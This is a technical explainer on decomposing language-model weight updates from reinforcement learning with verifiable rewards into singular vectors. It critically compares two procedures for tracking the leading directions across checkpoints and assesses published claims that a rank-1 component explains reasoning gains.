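# Tracking the leading singular vectors of weight updates during reinforcement learning to explain reasoning gains in language models

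## Weight updates, singular vectors and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage in building language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model scores higher afterwards, but it is hard to tell which part of the weight change caused the improvement, because training can change any of the weights.

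A language model's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The weight update is a matrix after training minus the same matrix before training. Singular value decomposition, a tool from linear algebra, splits this update into simple pieces ordered by size. The largest piece has a pair of directions, the leading singular vectors, which researchers can track across saved copies of the model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that the largest piece alone restores nearly all of the improvement in reasoning, and that it develops regularly enough for its later course to be predicted from its early one. If they are right, a long and noisy training process can be summarized by a few hundred pairs of vectors, each changing in a simple way.

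### The matrices that training changes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens. Three matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and averages their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts that average into a vector that the layer adds to the token's vector.

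The rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time. Its up matrix expands the token's vector into a longer one. Its gate matrix computes a factor for each entry of the longer vector, so that some entries pass and others shrink. Its down matrix then brings the product back to the original length. Together with the four attention matrices, this makes seven matrices per layer, or 252 in a 36-layer model.

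All seven do the same elementary thing: they take an input vector h and return the product Wh. Write W₀ for one of them in the starting model and W for the same matrix at some checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights at one training step. The weight update is

$$\Delta W = W - W_0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wh = W_0h + \Delta W\,h .$$

For any given input, the trained matrix returns what the old one would have returned plus a correction, ΔWh. (The inputs shift too, because the earlier layers have also changed.)

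### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe that many of the later experiments use, the rule gives +1 to a final answer equivalent to the reference answer and −1 to anything else, without grading the working. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the checking program for DeepSeek-R1 gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format, and ignored the reasoning in between. The source of the improvement is unclear in large part because the trainers never specify what better reasoning consists of.

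A reward has to become a change in the weights, and the usual route is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's attempts at a problem with each other. The model writes G answers, the checker returns rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an advantage

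$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers, the number Cai and colleagues used in their own runs, and two are correct. Under the ±1 rule, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, since the formula removes any shift or change of scale. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no learning signal.

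GRPO then assigns the advantage of an answer to every token in it, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Write ρ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and ρ̄ for the same ratio after clipping, which replaces any value below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε by the nearer limit. A token in answer i then contributes

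$$\min(\rho A_i,\ \bar{\rho}A_i)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The algorithm averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the G answers, and adjusts the weights to increase the expected result.

Without the clipping and the last term, this objective makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a fraction ε (often 0.2) beyond its old value in the direction the advantage favours, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model. Both restrain the update, so they may partly explain findings that RLVR updates are small.

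According to *Range-GRPO* (2026), the variant Dr. GRPO omits division by the standard deviation and averaging over answer length. Another variant, DAPO, removes the penalty for drift, raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and discards problems on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong.

### Two other ways to change a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies complete solutions, and each step raises the probability of their tokens, even if the model would never have written them. If a stronger model wrote the solutions, this is a form of distillation. RLVR trains on text that the model produced, so it can only build on correct solutions that the model already produces occasionally.

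Cai and colleagues use SFT as their main comparison for RLVR. The SFT and RLVR runs all started from Qwen3-8B-Base, but the SFT run used a different set of problems and a learning rate ten times as high. A difference between the resulting updates could therefore come from the training method, the problems or the learning rate.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the update and can be combined with SFT or RLVR. It freezes W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product BA is the update. If r is 1, the update is one column vector times one row vector. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, point out that the largest piece of an ordinary update has the same form. LoRA limits the rank before training begins, whereas Cai and colleagues train all the weights without that limit and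 reduce the rank of the update afterwards. Success with LoRA shows that a low-rank update can be enough, but not that unrestricted training finds the same one. When Ye and colleagues compared the updates of a rank-1 LoRA run with the largest pieces from full training, the overall similarity was close to zero, although the output directions agreed better than the input directions did.

### Splitting an update into components

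The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_ru_rv_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0 .$$

The u's all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the v's. The σ's are the singular values, and the number of terms, r, is the rank of the matrix. Each term is a rank-1 matrix, which means its rows are all multiples of a single row. The leading component, which Cai and colleagues call the "Rank-1 Subspace", is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to ΔW, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

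A small case shows the arithmetic, with entries far larger than those of a real update:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}}
+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}} .$$

Here σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, with u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with u₂ = (3, −1)/√10 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The sum of the squared entries of ΔW, called its energy, is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, which equals the sum of the squared singular values, 45 + 5. The leading component therefore holds 90 percent of the energy.

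When an input h arrives, the leading component adds

$$\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}h = \sigma_1\,(v_1\!\cdot h)\,u_1$$

to the output. The product v₁·h is a single number that measures how far the input points along v₁. The addition always lies along u₁, whatever the input, and σ₁ sets its strength. Cai and colleagues borrow the words key and value for this: v₁ selects the inputs that trigger the change, and u₁ is what the change writes into the output. In the example, the input (1, 1) lies exactly along v₁, and the leading component supplies the entire correction, (3, 9). The input (1, −1) is perpendicular to v₁, so the leading component adds nothing and the correction (3, −1) comes wholly from the second component. For (1, 0) both take part.

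A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, but its leading component can be described with only 8,193 numbers.

Ye and colleagues offer a derivation for why one component might stand out. For a single token, the gradient of its probability with respect to W, meaning the change in W that would raise the probability fastest, is δxᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and δ is the signal that comes back from the output. This matrix has rank 1, and the gradient for a whole batch is an average of such matrices weighted by the advantages. They take this as support for the importance of the leading component in RLVR. However, the same algebra applies to other training methods, including SFT, whose gradients are also averages of terms δxᵀ, so the derivation reveals little about reinforcement learning in particular. The average can also have a higher rank than its terms,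 as in the 2×2 example, where two rank-1 matrices add up to a matrix of rank 2. The average stays close to rank 1 only if δ and x are largely similar across tokens, which has to be measured.

### What Cai and colleagues claim

Their first central claim, "Rank-1 Dominance", is that the leading component "nearly fully determines" the improvement in reasoning and recovers over 99 percent of it, both at intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training. Their second, "Rank-1 Linear Dynamics", is that this component evolves linearly during training. AlphaRL, the method they build on these claims, extrapolates from early checkpoints to skip the rest of the run.

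"Rank-1" applies to each matrix separately. The altered model receives one component per matrix, each with its own u₁ and v₁, so the model as a whole has no single reasoning direction. Cai and colleagues also scale up each component before adding it so that its norm (its overall size) equals that of the full update. Their 99 percent is an average of relative accuracy, which is the altered model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If the starting model already solves some problems, this ratio differs from the share of the gain recovered.

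"Linearly" is even less precise. Cai and colleagues write "approximately linear" on their conference poster, and the statistic they report measures how well a linear formula maps u₁ to accuracy. It does not measure whether u₁ itself moves along a straight line from step to step.

The final version of the paper, which Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, cites 13 models and 10 algorithms, up from 8 and 7 in earlier abstracts. Only six of the ten algorithms are reinforcement learning methods, one of them self-play at simple games. The other four are SFT, distillation from a stronger model's texts, on-policy distillation (in which the weaker model writes and the stronger one corrects) and direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). The first two serve as contrasts in which, according to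 the paper, neither property appeared. The last two fall somewhere in between, and according to an appendix, low-rank updates are "not unique to RL". Most of the models descend from Alibaba's Qwen family, with a Llama and a GLM model as the main exceptions.

### Five meanings of "explains the gain"

The claim that the leading component explains better reasoning can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

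| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | The leading component makes up most of ΔW | Its share of the energy, against the share that chance would give |
| Suffices | The starting model plus the leading components reasons as well as the trained model | Accuracy of that altered model, against other directions of the same size |
| Is necessary | The trained model minus the leading components loses the gain | Accuracy after removal, against removal of other components |
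| Forecasts | Early checkpoints predict later weights or accuracy | Error on checkpoints left out of the fit, against simple extrapolation |
| Identifies the mechanism | What v₁ responds to and what u₁ writes account for the additional correct answers | Interventions on the model's internal states that trace the effect step by step |

The leading component of a weight update can be enough to carry an ability without describing most of the update. Ye and colleagues find that the components after the first hold almost all of the energy of RLVR updates, yet they accept that the first carries the mathematical ability once it is enlarged. The enlargement matters because the model being tested then contains a larger version of the component than training produced.

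The leading components of an update can be sufficient for mathematics but not for other tasks. Ye and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO and kept only the enlarged leading components of its update. The model's score fell from 53.4 to 46.7 on a test of following instructions, and from 68.3 to 64.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

The verb "determines" also suggests that the leading component is necessary, and adding components to the starting model cannot establish that. There is some reason to doubt it, because when Cai and colleagues added other single components in place of the leading one, several with large singular values also raised accuracy substantially. If the ability is spread over components that can partly replace one another, removing the largest may lower accuracy only slightly.

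Forecasting accuracy from u₁ requires the fewest assumptions about causes. Accuracy mostly rises over a successful run, as do the step count and total electricity use, so either of these would predict the next checkpoint's accuracy fairly well. A good forecast from u₁ becomes interesting when it beats such trivial predictors.

The claim about mechanism is the most ambitious of the five. Even a component that is both sufficient and necessary might only make the model open its answers in a careful style it already had, or it might improve the individual steps of a calculation. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. Cai and colleagues leave for future work the use of causal tracing, which alters a model's internal states one at a time to see which of them change the output.

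## Extracting the leading directions from a series of checkpoints

All five claims depend on which direction a researcher extracts from the saved checkpoints, and the papers use two procedures. Cai and colleagues decompose each checkpoint's update separately (procedure A). Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, collect one matrix's updates from the whole run in a single table and decompose the table once (procedure B). Both groups call their result "rank-1", but these are different kinds of object, and they can disagree completely on the same training run.

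### Procedure A: a decomposition at every checkpoint

For each matrix in the model, procedure A has three steps:

1. Subtract the starting matrix W₀ from the matrix at checkpoint t, which gives ΔWₜ.
2. Compute the SVD of ΔWₜ and keep only σ₁, u₁ and v₁.
3. Repeat this for every checkpoint and put the u₁ vectors in order of training step.

Cai and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every training batch, and they call the ordered sequence of a matrix's u₁ vectors its "update trajectory". The trajectory leaves out the input directions v₁, so a matrix could come to respond to quite different inputs during training without changing its trajectory, as long as u₁ stayed the same.

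The SVD is computed separately for each checkpoint, and no step matches the u₁ of one checkpoint with the u₁ of the next. Wei and colleagues object that u₁ is a new direction at every checkpoint and "may rotate" over the run, so a forecast built on it has no fixed axis.

### Procedure B: one decomposition for the whole run

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and saved a checkpoint at every step. For each matrix, with m rows and n columns, they proceed as follows:

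1. Compute the update ΔWₜ for each of the T checkpoints, always subtracting W₀.
2. Flatten each update, which means writing its entries as one long row of mn numbers.
3. Stack the T rows into a matrix M.
4. Compute the SVD of M and keep the top right singular vector, a list of mn numbers.

Reshaped into m rows and n columns, this vector is the trajectory direction D. Each checkpoint then needs only one number, its coefficient cₜ, which is the sum of the products of matching entries of ΔWₜ and D. The reconstructed matrix is

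$$\hat W_t = W_0 + c_t\,D .$$

Wei and colleagues use v₁ for the flattened D, while Cai and colleagues use it for the input direction.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and 500 checkpoints, M has 8.4 billion entries, too many for a routine SVD. Wei and colleagues avoid that SVD by computing the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ, whose entry in row s and column t is the dot product of the flattened updates at checkpoints s and t. G has only 500 rows and 500 columns, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of M. If a is the top eigenvector of G and σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, the flattened D is Mᵀa/σ₁. Squaring makes the smallest singular values somewhat less accurate. In 32-bit arithmetic, those below about 1/4,000 of the largest are lost to rounding error, but the leading direction is unaffected.

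Tang, Zhang and Hao (2023) used a forerunner of Procedure B, which they called "temporal SVD", in classical deep reinforcement learning, where the learner is a small control network. In *The Ladder in Chaos*, they trained such networks to move simulated robots, saved the weights at intervals and decomposed the stacked weights layer by layer. While performance was improving, the network's coordinate along the top direction changed almost steadily in one direction, and its coordinates along lower-ranked directions oscillated, with the frequency rising at each lower rank. However, a random walk with independent steps in a space with many dimensions also produces this pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about learning.

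### The same run through both procedures

Write diag(a, b) for a 2×2 matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and suppose that a run has two checkpoints:

$$\Delta W_1=\operatorname{diag}(1.0,\ 0.9),\qquad \Delta W_2=\operatorname{diag}(1.8,\ 1.9).$$

Between the two checkpoints, the matrix changes from diag(1.0, 0.9) to diag(1.8, 1.9), so both entries roughly double. Procedure A returns σ₁ = 1.0 with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 0) at the first checkpoint, and σ₁ = 1.9 with u₁ = v₁ = (0, 1) at the second. The leading vector has turned 90 degrees because the second entry is now slightly larger than the first. If the weights moved in a straight line between the checkpoints, the switch happened halfway, at diag(1.4, 1.4), where the singular values tie, even though nothing unusual happened to the weights at that point.

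For procedure B the flattened rows are (1.0, 0, 0, 0.9) and (1.8, 0, 0, 1.9), and the Gram matrix is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1.81&3.51\\3.51&6.85\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 8.651 and 0.009, so a single direction, D ≈ diag(0.70, 0.71), holds 99.9 percent of the energy of M. The coefficients are 1.34 and 2.62, which give reconstructed updates of diag(0.94, 0.96) and diag(1.83, 1.87), close to the real ones.

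As a matrix, though, D has rank 2. Its two singular values are nearly equal, so its leading component holds only 51 percent of its energy. The rank-1 matrix in procedure B is the reconstructed table of time steps by weights.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| What the SVD splits | ΔW at one checkpoint (m × n) | All flattened updates of a matrix (T × mn) |
| What it returns | A pair u₁, v₁ and a size σ₁ for every checkpoint | One direction D and a coefficient for every checkpoint |
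| Numbers to store (4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 500 checkpoints) | 4.1 million | 16.8 million |
| What "rank-1" restricts | The form of each update | The path from one update to the next |
| When the reduction loses nothing | Every update is a single product σuvᵀ | All updates are multiples of one matrix |

Neither kind of simplicity implies the other. If the updates were diag(1, 0) and then diag(0, 1), procedure A would reproduce each exactly, but no single trajectory direction could capture more than half the energy. If the update were a growing multiple of the identity matrix, D would capture every update, but procedure A would have no leading direction to find because all the singular values would be equal. The two procedures agree when every update is a multiple of the same uvᵀ.

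Wei and colleagues report that checkpoints rebuilt from D keep nearly all of the gain on MATH. This does not replicate Cai and colleagues' finding, because D may contain thousands of components of the kind that procedure A discards. An SVD of the reshaped D would show how far the two results concern the same thing.

### What to subtract

The example subtracted W₀ from both checkpoints. Tang and colleagues stacked the weights without subtracting the starting weights, which may do little harm for a network that starts from random weights and moves far from them. In a language model, the update is small compared with the starting weights, so those weights would dominate the top direction. Suppose the matrix in the example began as W₀ = diag(10, −10). The stacked rows would then contain diag(11, −9.1) and diag(11.8, −8.1). Their top direction, about diag(0.80, −0.60), holds 99.8 percent of the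 energy, nearly the same as before, but it mostly reflects W₀, and its cosine with D is only 0.13.

Another option is to subtract the previous checkpoint, which isolates the change within one interval. Updates measured from W₀ overlap because the update at step 500 includes the changes from the first 400 steps. If every step were the same size and went in an independent random direction, the updates at steps 400 and 500 would still have a cosine similarity of about √(400/500) = 0.89. The overlap therefore accounts for part of any high similarity between late updates. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints avoid this overlap, but they are small, and gradient noise and rounding error make up a larger share of them.

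The term "starting model" is ambiguous when training had several stages. Ye and colleagues extracted the leading components of Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 by subtracting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training between these two models consisted of a first round of SFT, then GRPO, then another round of SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Adding the enlarged leading components to the Instruct model gave a score of 66.1 on a safety benchmark, compared with 45.2 for the fully trained model. The same operation lowered the safety score in their other four models. Ye and colleagues attribute the exception to the SFT stages, whose large weight changes are part of the extracted component. To study reinforcement learning alone, they would have had to subtract the checkpoint from which GRPO started.

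The updates can also be centred by subtracting their average from every row of M before the SVD. The top direction then gives the line through that average along which the checkpoints vary most. Wei and colleagues do not centre, so their line passes through the starting model. In the example, centring turns the direction by about 6 degrees, from diag(0.70, 0.71) to diag(0.62, 0.78), and raises the share to exactly 100 percent because two points always lie on a line. Without centring, the top direction can have a high share merely because all the updates lie on the same side of W₀. The uncentred share is a share of energy, and calling it "explained variance", as Wei and colleagues do, could confuse it with the centred quantity.

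A direction's share also depends on whether one squares the singular values. Tang and colleagues add them up without squaring. In the example, this gives the top direction 96.9 percent, compared with 99.9 percent using squares. A long tail of small values makes the gap far wider. If one singular value is 10 and a hundred others are 1, the largest makes up 9 percent of the sum but half of the sum of squares.

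### Signs and near-ties

The SVD determines u₁ and v₁ only up to a joint change of sign. Software may return either (u₁, v₁) or (−u₁, −v₁), because both pairs give the same matrix u₁v₁ᵀ and therefore the same leading component. Anyone who tracks u₁ alone can then see it reverse from one checkpoint to the next without any change in the model. Flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ whenever u₁ has a negative dot product with the previous checkpoint's u₁ corrects this.

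Cai and colleagues stack the u₁ vectors, scale each entry to zero mean and unit variance, and regress accuracy on the result, but they do not mention aligning the vectors' signs. Random sign flips would be much larger than any real movement of u₁, and the smooth paths shown for many matrices suggest that flips were not common there. For other matrices, they report irregular paths with "frequent directional shifts", which they attribute to noisy gradients. Unaligned signs or near-ties between singular values would look much the same, so it would be worth ruling both out before inferring a matrix's role from its path.

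Mismatched signs could also cause errors in AlphaRL. According to Wei and colleagues, it pairs a predicted output vector with the v₁ of the last observed checkpoint. If their signs did not match, the forecast would move the weights in the wrong direction. Procedure B has one arbitrary sign for the entire run, which does not affect the reconstructed checkpoints because flipping the sign of D also flips the sign of every coefficient.

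Near-ties are harder to repair, because the information about direction is then really absent. Suppose that a matrix with singular values σ₁ and σ₂ changes by a matrix E, through further training or through rounding. Let θᵤ and θᵥ be the angles by which u₁ and v₁ turn, ignoring sign, and let ‖E‖₂ be the largest singular value of E. A theorem by Per-Åke Wedin, which carries an earlier result of Chandler Davis and William Kahan on symmetric matrices over to singular vectors, gives the bound

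$$\max(\sin\theta_u,\ \sin\theta_v)\ \le\ \frac{\lVert E\rVert_2}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2-\lVert E\rVert_2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. At the first checkpoint of the example the gap σ₁ − σ₂ is 0.1. A change of size 0.01 can then turn the leading vectors by at most 6.4 degrees. Had the gap been 1.0, the limit would have been 0.6 degrees. Once the change reaches half the gap, the bound allows any angle at all, and in the example it is easy to see why: lowering the first entry by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 produces an exact tie. The real change between the two checkpoints has size 1.0, ten times the gap, so procedure A gives no assurance that its two leading vectors have anything to do with each other.

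Stable tracking therefore requires σ₁, however large, to exceed σ₂ by much more than the weights change between checkpoints. Near-ties also slow the common shortcut of computing only the top singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying a vector by ΔW and its transpose. Each round multiplies the second component, relative to the first, by (σ₂/σ₁)². With singular values of 1.0 and 0.9, reducing it ten-thousandfold takes 44 rounds, and a program that stops early returns a mixture of the two directions.

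The same bound applies to procedure B, with the singular values of M in place of those of ΔW. In the example these are 2.94 and 0.10, so D is stable even though u₁ is not. The two values would be closer together if the path bent sharply. Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of their forecasts depended on how many early steps they used to estimate D, and that the best number differed between models. They suggest choosing this number by monitoring the gaps between singular values during training.

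### Comparing the directions of two checkpoints

Once the signs no longer matter, the natural measure of similarity is the absolute cosine |u₁·u₁′|, where the prime marks the other checkpoint, or the corresponding angle. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries have an absolute cosine of about 0.012 on average, which is an angle of 89.3 degrees. Even an angle of 84 degrees can therefore indicate a relation, because its cosine of 0.10 is more than six times the typical deviation from zero for random vectors.

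When σ₁ and σ₂ are close, it is better to compare the planes spanned by the top two vectors, or more generally the spaces spanned by the top k. If the columns of U and U′ are the top k output vectors at the two checkpoints, the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the k principal angles between these spaces. Suppose the two coordinates in the example were part of a much larger matrix whose other singular values were all small. The leading vectors at the two checkpoints would still be at right angles, but both principal angles between the top-two planes would be zero, because the top two vectors would only have switched order within the same plane.

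Output and input directions deserve separate figures. For two leading components, the ordinary cosine between the matrices (the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by both norms) equals

$$(u_1\cdot u_1')\,(v_1\cdot v_1').$$

The product of the output and input cosines needs no sign alignment, but it is small whenever either cosine is small. For example, an output cosine of 0.5 and an input cosine of 0.05 give a product of 0.025, which hides the agreement on the output side.

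Ye and colleagues measured both angles when comparing LoRA with full training, but their near-zero figure for overall similarity is doubtful. The printed formula multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and then takes the norm of the result, instead of adding up the products. For a rank-1 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns whose vectors have normally distributed entries, this formula gives about 0.0007 when the matrix is compared with itself. If the code follows the printed formula, the result would be near zero whether or not the updates differ, so it is not evidence that they do. The angles do not have this problem, so the finding about the output directions stands.

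### Spacing, number precision and LoRA

Saving 500 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes about 8 terabytes, so it is very tempting to save fewer. For procedure A, wider spacing leaves each decomposition unchanged but makes the vectors of neighbouring checkpoints harder to match, since more change accumulates between them. Closer spacing would have shown that the jump in the example came at a tie, but it would not have removed the jump.

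In procedure B, the spacing of the checkpoints changes the result itself, because every checkpoint adds a row to M and each row influences the fit in proportion to its energy. In the example, the second row has 3.8 times the energy of the first. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wei and colleagues fitted D to all 500 steps and compared it with the real updates. The average cosine similarity was 0.50 at step 100 and rose to 0.91 at about step 400. They attribute the low early value to noisier early updates, which is plausible, but the large late updates would also pull D towards them even if the early updates were no noisier. Scaling all rows to the same length before the SVD would separate the two explanations.

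Precision matters because the changes are tiny. Wei and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth with the AdamW optimizer, so a weight moves by roughly that much per step at most. Training software commonly accumulates updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights but saves checkpoints in a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, the most common of these formats, neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. Because values are rounded to the nearest number, a weight of that size would have to move half that distance, or about 60 steps in the same direction, before a bfloat16 checkpoint showed any change. Cai and colleagues used the same learning rate but trained in Float16, whose numbers are eight times as closely spaced in this range, so about eight steps would be enough.

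Rounding biases the recorded update toward small weights. Stored values are spaced more finely at small magnitudes, so a change that is preserved in a small weight can be lost in a larger one. This error affects early checkpoints most, which is a problem for any method that forecasts from them. Computing the SVD in 32-bit precision cannot recover changes that were lost when the checkpoint was saved.

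LoRA adds another complication because it limits the update's rank in advance. At rank 1, the leading component is the entire update, so procedure A would show perfect concentration whatever the model had learned. At rank 16, the leading component holds at least a sixteenth of the energy. An update that is low-rank at each checkpoint can still change direction during training. If the two vectors of a rank-1 adapter keep turning, its flattened updates can spread over many directions in procedure B. Tracking the LoRA factors B and A separately is also a mistake. Doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged, so only their product has a definite direction.

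### Rescaling the leading component

The rescaling factor by which Cai and colleagues enlarge each leading component is

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}\rVert}.$$

The norm in this formula must be the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, the square root of the energy. Cai and colleagues call it the "L2 norm", which for a matrix often means the spectral norm, the largest singular value. But ΔW and its leading component have the same largest singular value, σ₁, so with the spectral norm α would always be 1 and the rescaling would have no effect. Ye and colleagues explicitly name the Frobenius norm when they describe the same step. Cai and colleagues also report in their appendix that the norm of the unscaled component is 19.3 percent of the norm of the whole update for a DAPO run, whereas with the spectral norm it would be 100 percent.

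With the Frobenius norm,

$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}}{\sigma_1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}},$$

where p is the leading component's share of the energy. The factor is 1 if the update has rank 1, and it can reach √r, or 64 for a matrix of rank 4,096. In the example it is 1.35 at the first checkpoint and 1.38 at the second. A norm fraction of 19.3 percent corresponds to an α of about 5, so the altered model moves along u₁v₁ᵀ about five times as far as the trained model did.

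Multiplying the component by α makes it a worse approximation of the update. Let s = σ₁/‖ΔW‖_F. The unscaled component is ‖ΔW‖_F √(1 − s²) away from the full update, and the rescaled one is ‖ΔW‖_F √(2(1 − s)) away. The starting matrix is ‖ΔW‖_F away from the trained matrix, so whenever s is below one half, the altered matrix is farther from the trained matrix than the starting matrix is. At s = 0.193, it is 1.27 times as far. The altered model may still solve the same problems, because distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour. But its accuracy then shows what an enlarged change along one direction can do, not how much that direction contributed inside the trained model.

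The rescaling also changes AlphaRL's inputs, which are the vectors ασ₁u₁. Since ασ₁ equals ‖ΔW‖_F, σ₁ cancels out, and each vector has the direction of u₁ and a length equal to the Frobenius norm of the whole update. Growth in the other components therefore makes the vector longer even if σ₁ stays constant.

Procedure B, as Wei and colleagues define it, has no such factor. The coefficient cₜ comes from a plain projection, so the norm of the reconstructed update divided by the norm of the real one must equal the absolute cosine between them. But they report a norm ratio "close to 1.0" for the same reconstruction that had an average cosine of 0.50 at step 100, which does not obviously fit. The two numbers can be consistent if they averaged the cosine over matrices but computed the ratio for the whole model, where a few matrices with large updates could dominate. Otherwise, some rescaling must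 have entered the calculation.

### What a study should report

Most of these choices take one line to state, and without them a reader cannot tell whether a jump or a smooth path belongs to the model or to the procedure. A study that tracks leading directions should give:

- the procedure, A or B, and for procedure B the singular values of D after reshaping;
- the exact checkpoint that it subtracts, with any training stage other than reinforcement learning that lies in between;
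- the training steps of all the checkpoints it uses, and any centring or scaling of the rows;
- the number format of the saved weights;
- σ₁, σ₂ and the size of the change between neighbouring checkpoints, for every matrix;
- the rule for aligning signs;
- similarities for output and input directions separately, next to the value for random vectors of the same length;
- the norm behind α, the value of α for every matrix, and accuracy with and without rescaling;
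- for LoRA runs, the rank.

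## Measuring how concentrated the update is

Checking whether the leading component makes up most of the update requires only the weights, but the answer depends a good deal on the measure. In Cai and colleagues' own data, the leading component stands out clearly from the others but holds only a small part of the update.

### Counting the directions in an update

Component i's share of the energy is pᵢ, and these shares add up to 1. Its share of the norm is √pᵢ. If an update has more than one nonzero component, each one's norm share is larger than its energy share, and the norm shares add up to more than 1. For example, if an update has four equal components, each holds 25 percent of the energy but 50 percent of the norm.

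Three other measures turn the shares into a number of directions:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{1}{p_1},\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all equal k when k components share the energy evenly. The stable rank is also the square of the rescaling factor α. The three measures diverge when there is one large component and a long tail of small ones. For example, if the leading component of a rank-4,096 matrix holds 3.7 percent of the energy and the other 4,095 share the rest evenly, the stable rank is 27, the participation ratio is about 620 and the effective rank is about 3,500. A researcher could therefore correctly call the same update low-dimensional based on its stable rank or high-dimensional based on its effective rank.

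### The shares under five training methods

The 3.7 percent comes from a table in which Cai and colleagues compare updates from five training methods. They report shares of the norm, and squaring these gives shares of the energy. The last row below is calculated for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with independent random entries.

| Training method | Average update norm | Leading component, share of norm | Share of energy | α | Top 1% of components, share of norm | Share of energy |
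|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2 | 36.5% | 13.3% |
| Distillation from a stronger model's texts | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 7.9 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.79 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 8.8 | 24.1% | 5.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 9.6 | 24.8% | 6.1% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 13.0 | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| Random matrix | – | 3.1% | 0.1% | 32 | 19.5% | 3.8% |

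The random row is needed because even pure noise has a largest component. For an n-by-n matrix of independent entries, the largest singular value is about 2/√n of the Frobenius norm. The leading component of the DAPO update holds about 38 times the energy expected by chance, and that of the SFT update about six times. The DAPO update therefore has a spike, but 96 percent of its energy lies outside that spike, in a long tail like the one in Ye and colleagues' RLVR updates. "Dominance" can therefore only refer to the leading component's function, not its size.

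The conversion to energy is a little rough because the published shares are presumably averages over many matrices. If half the matrices had a norm share of 30 percent and the other half 8.6 percent, the average would still be 19.3 percent, but the average energy share would be 4.9 percent instead of 3.7. Publishing σ₁ and the norm for every matrix would make the conversion exact.

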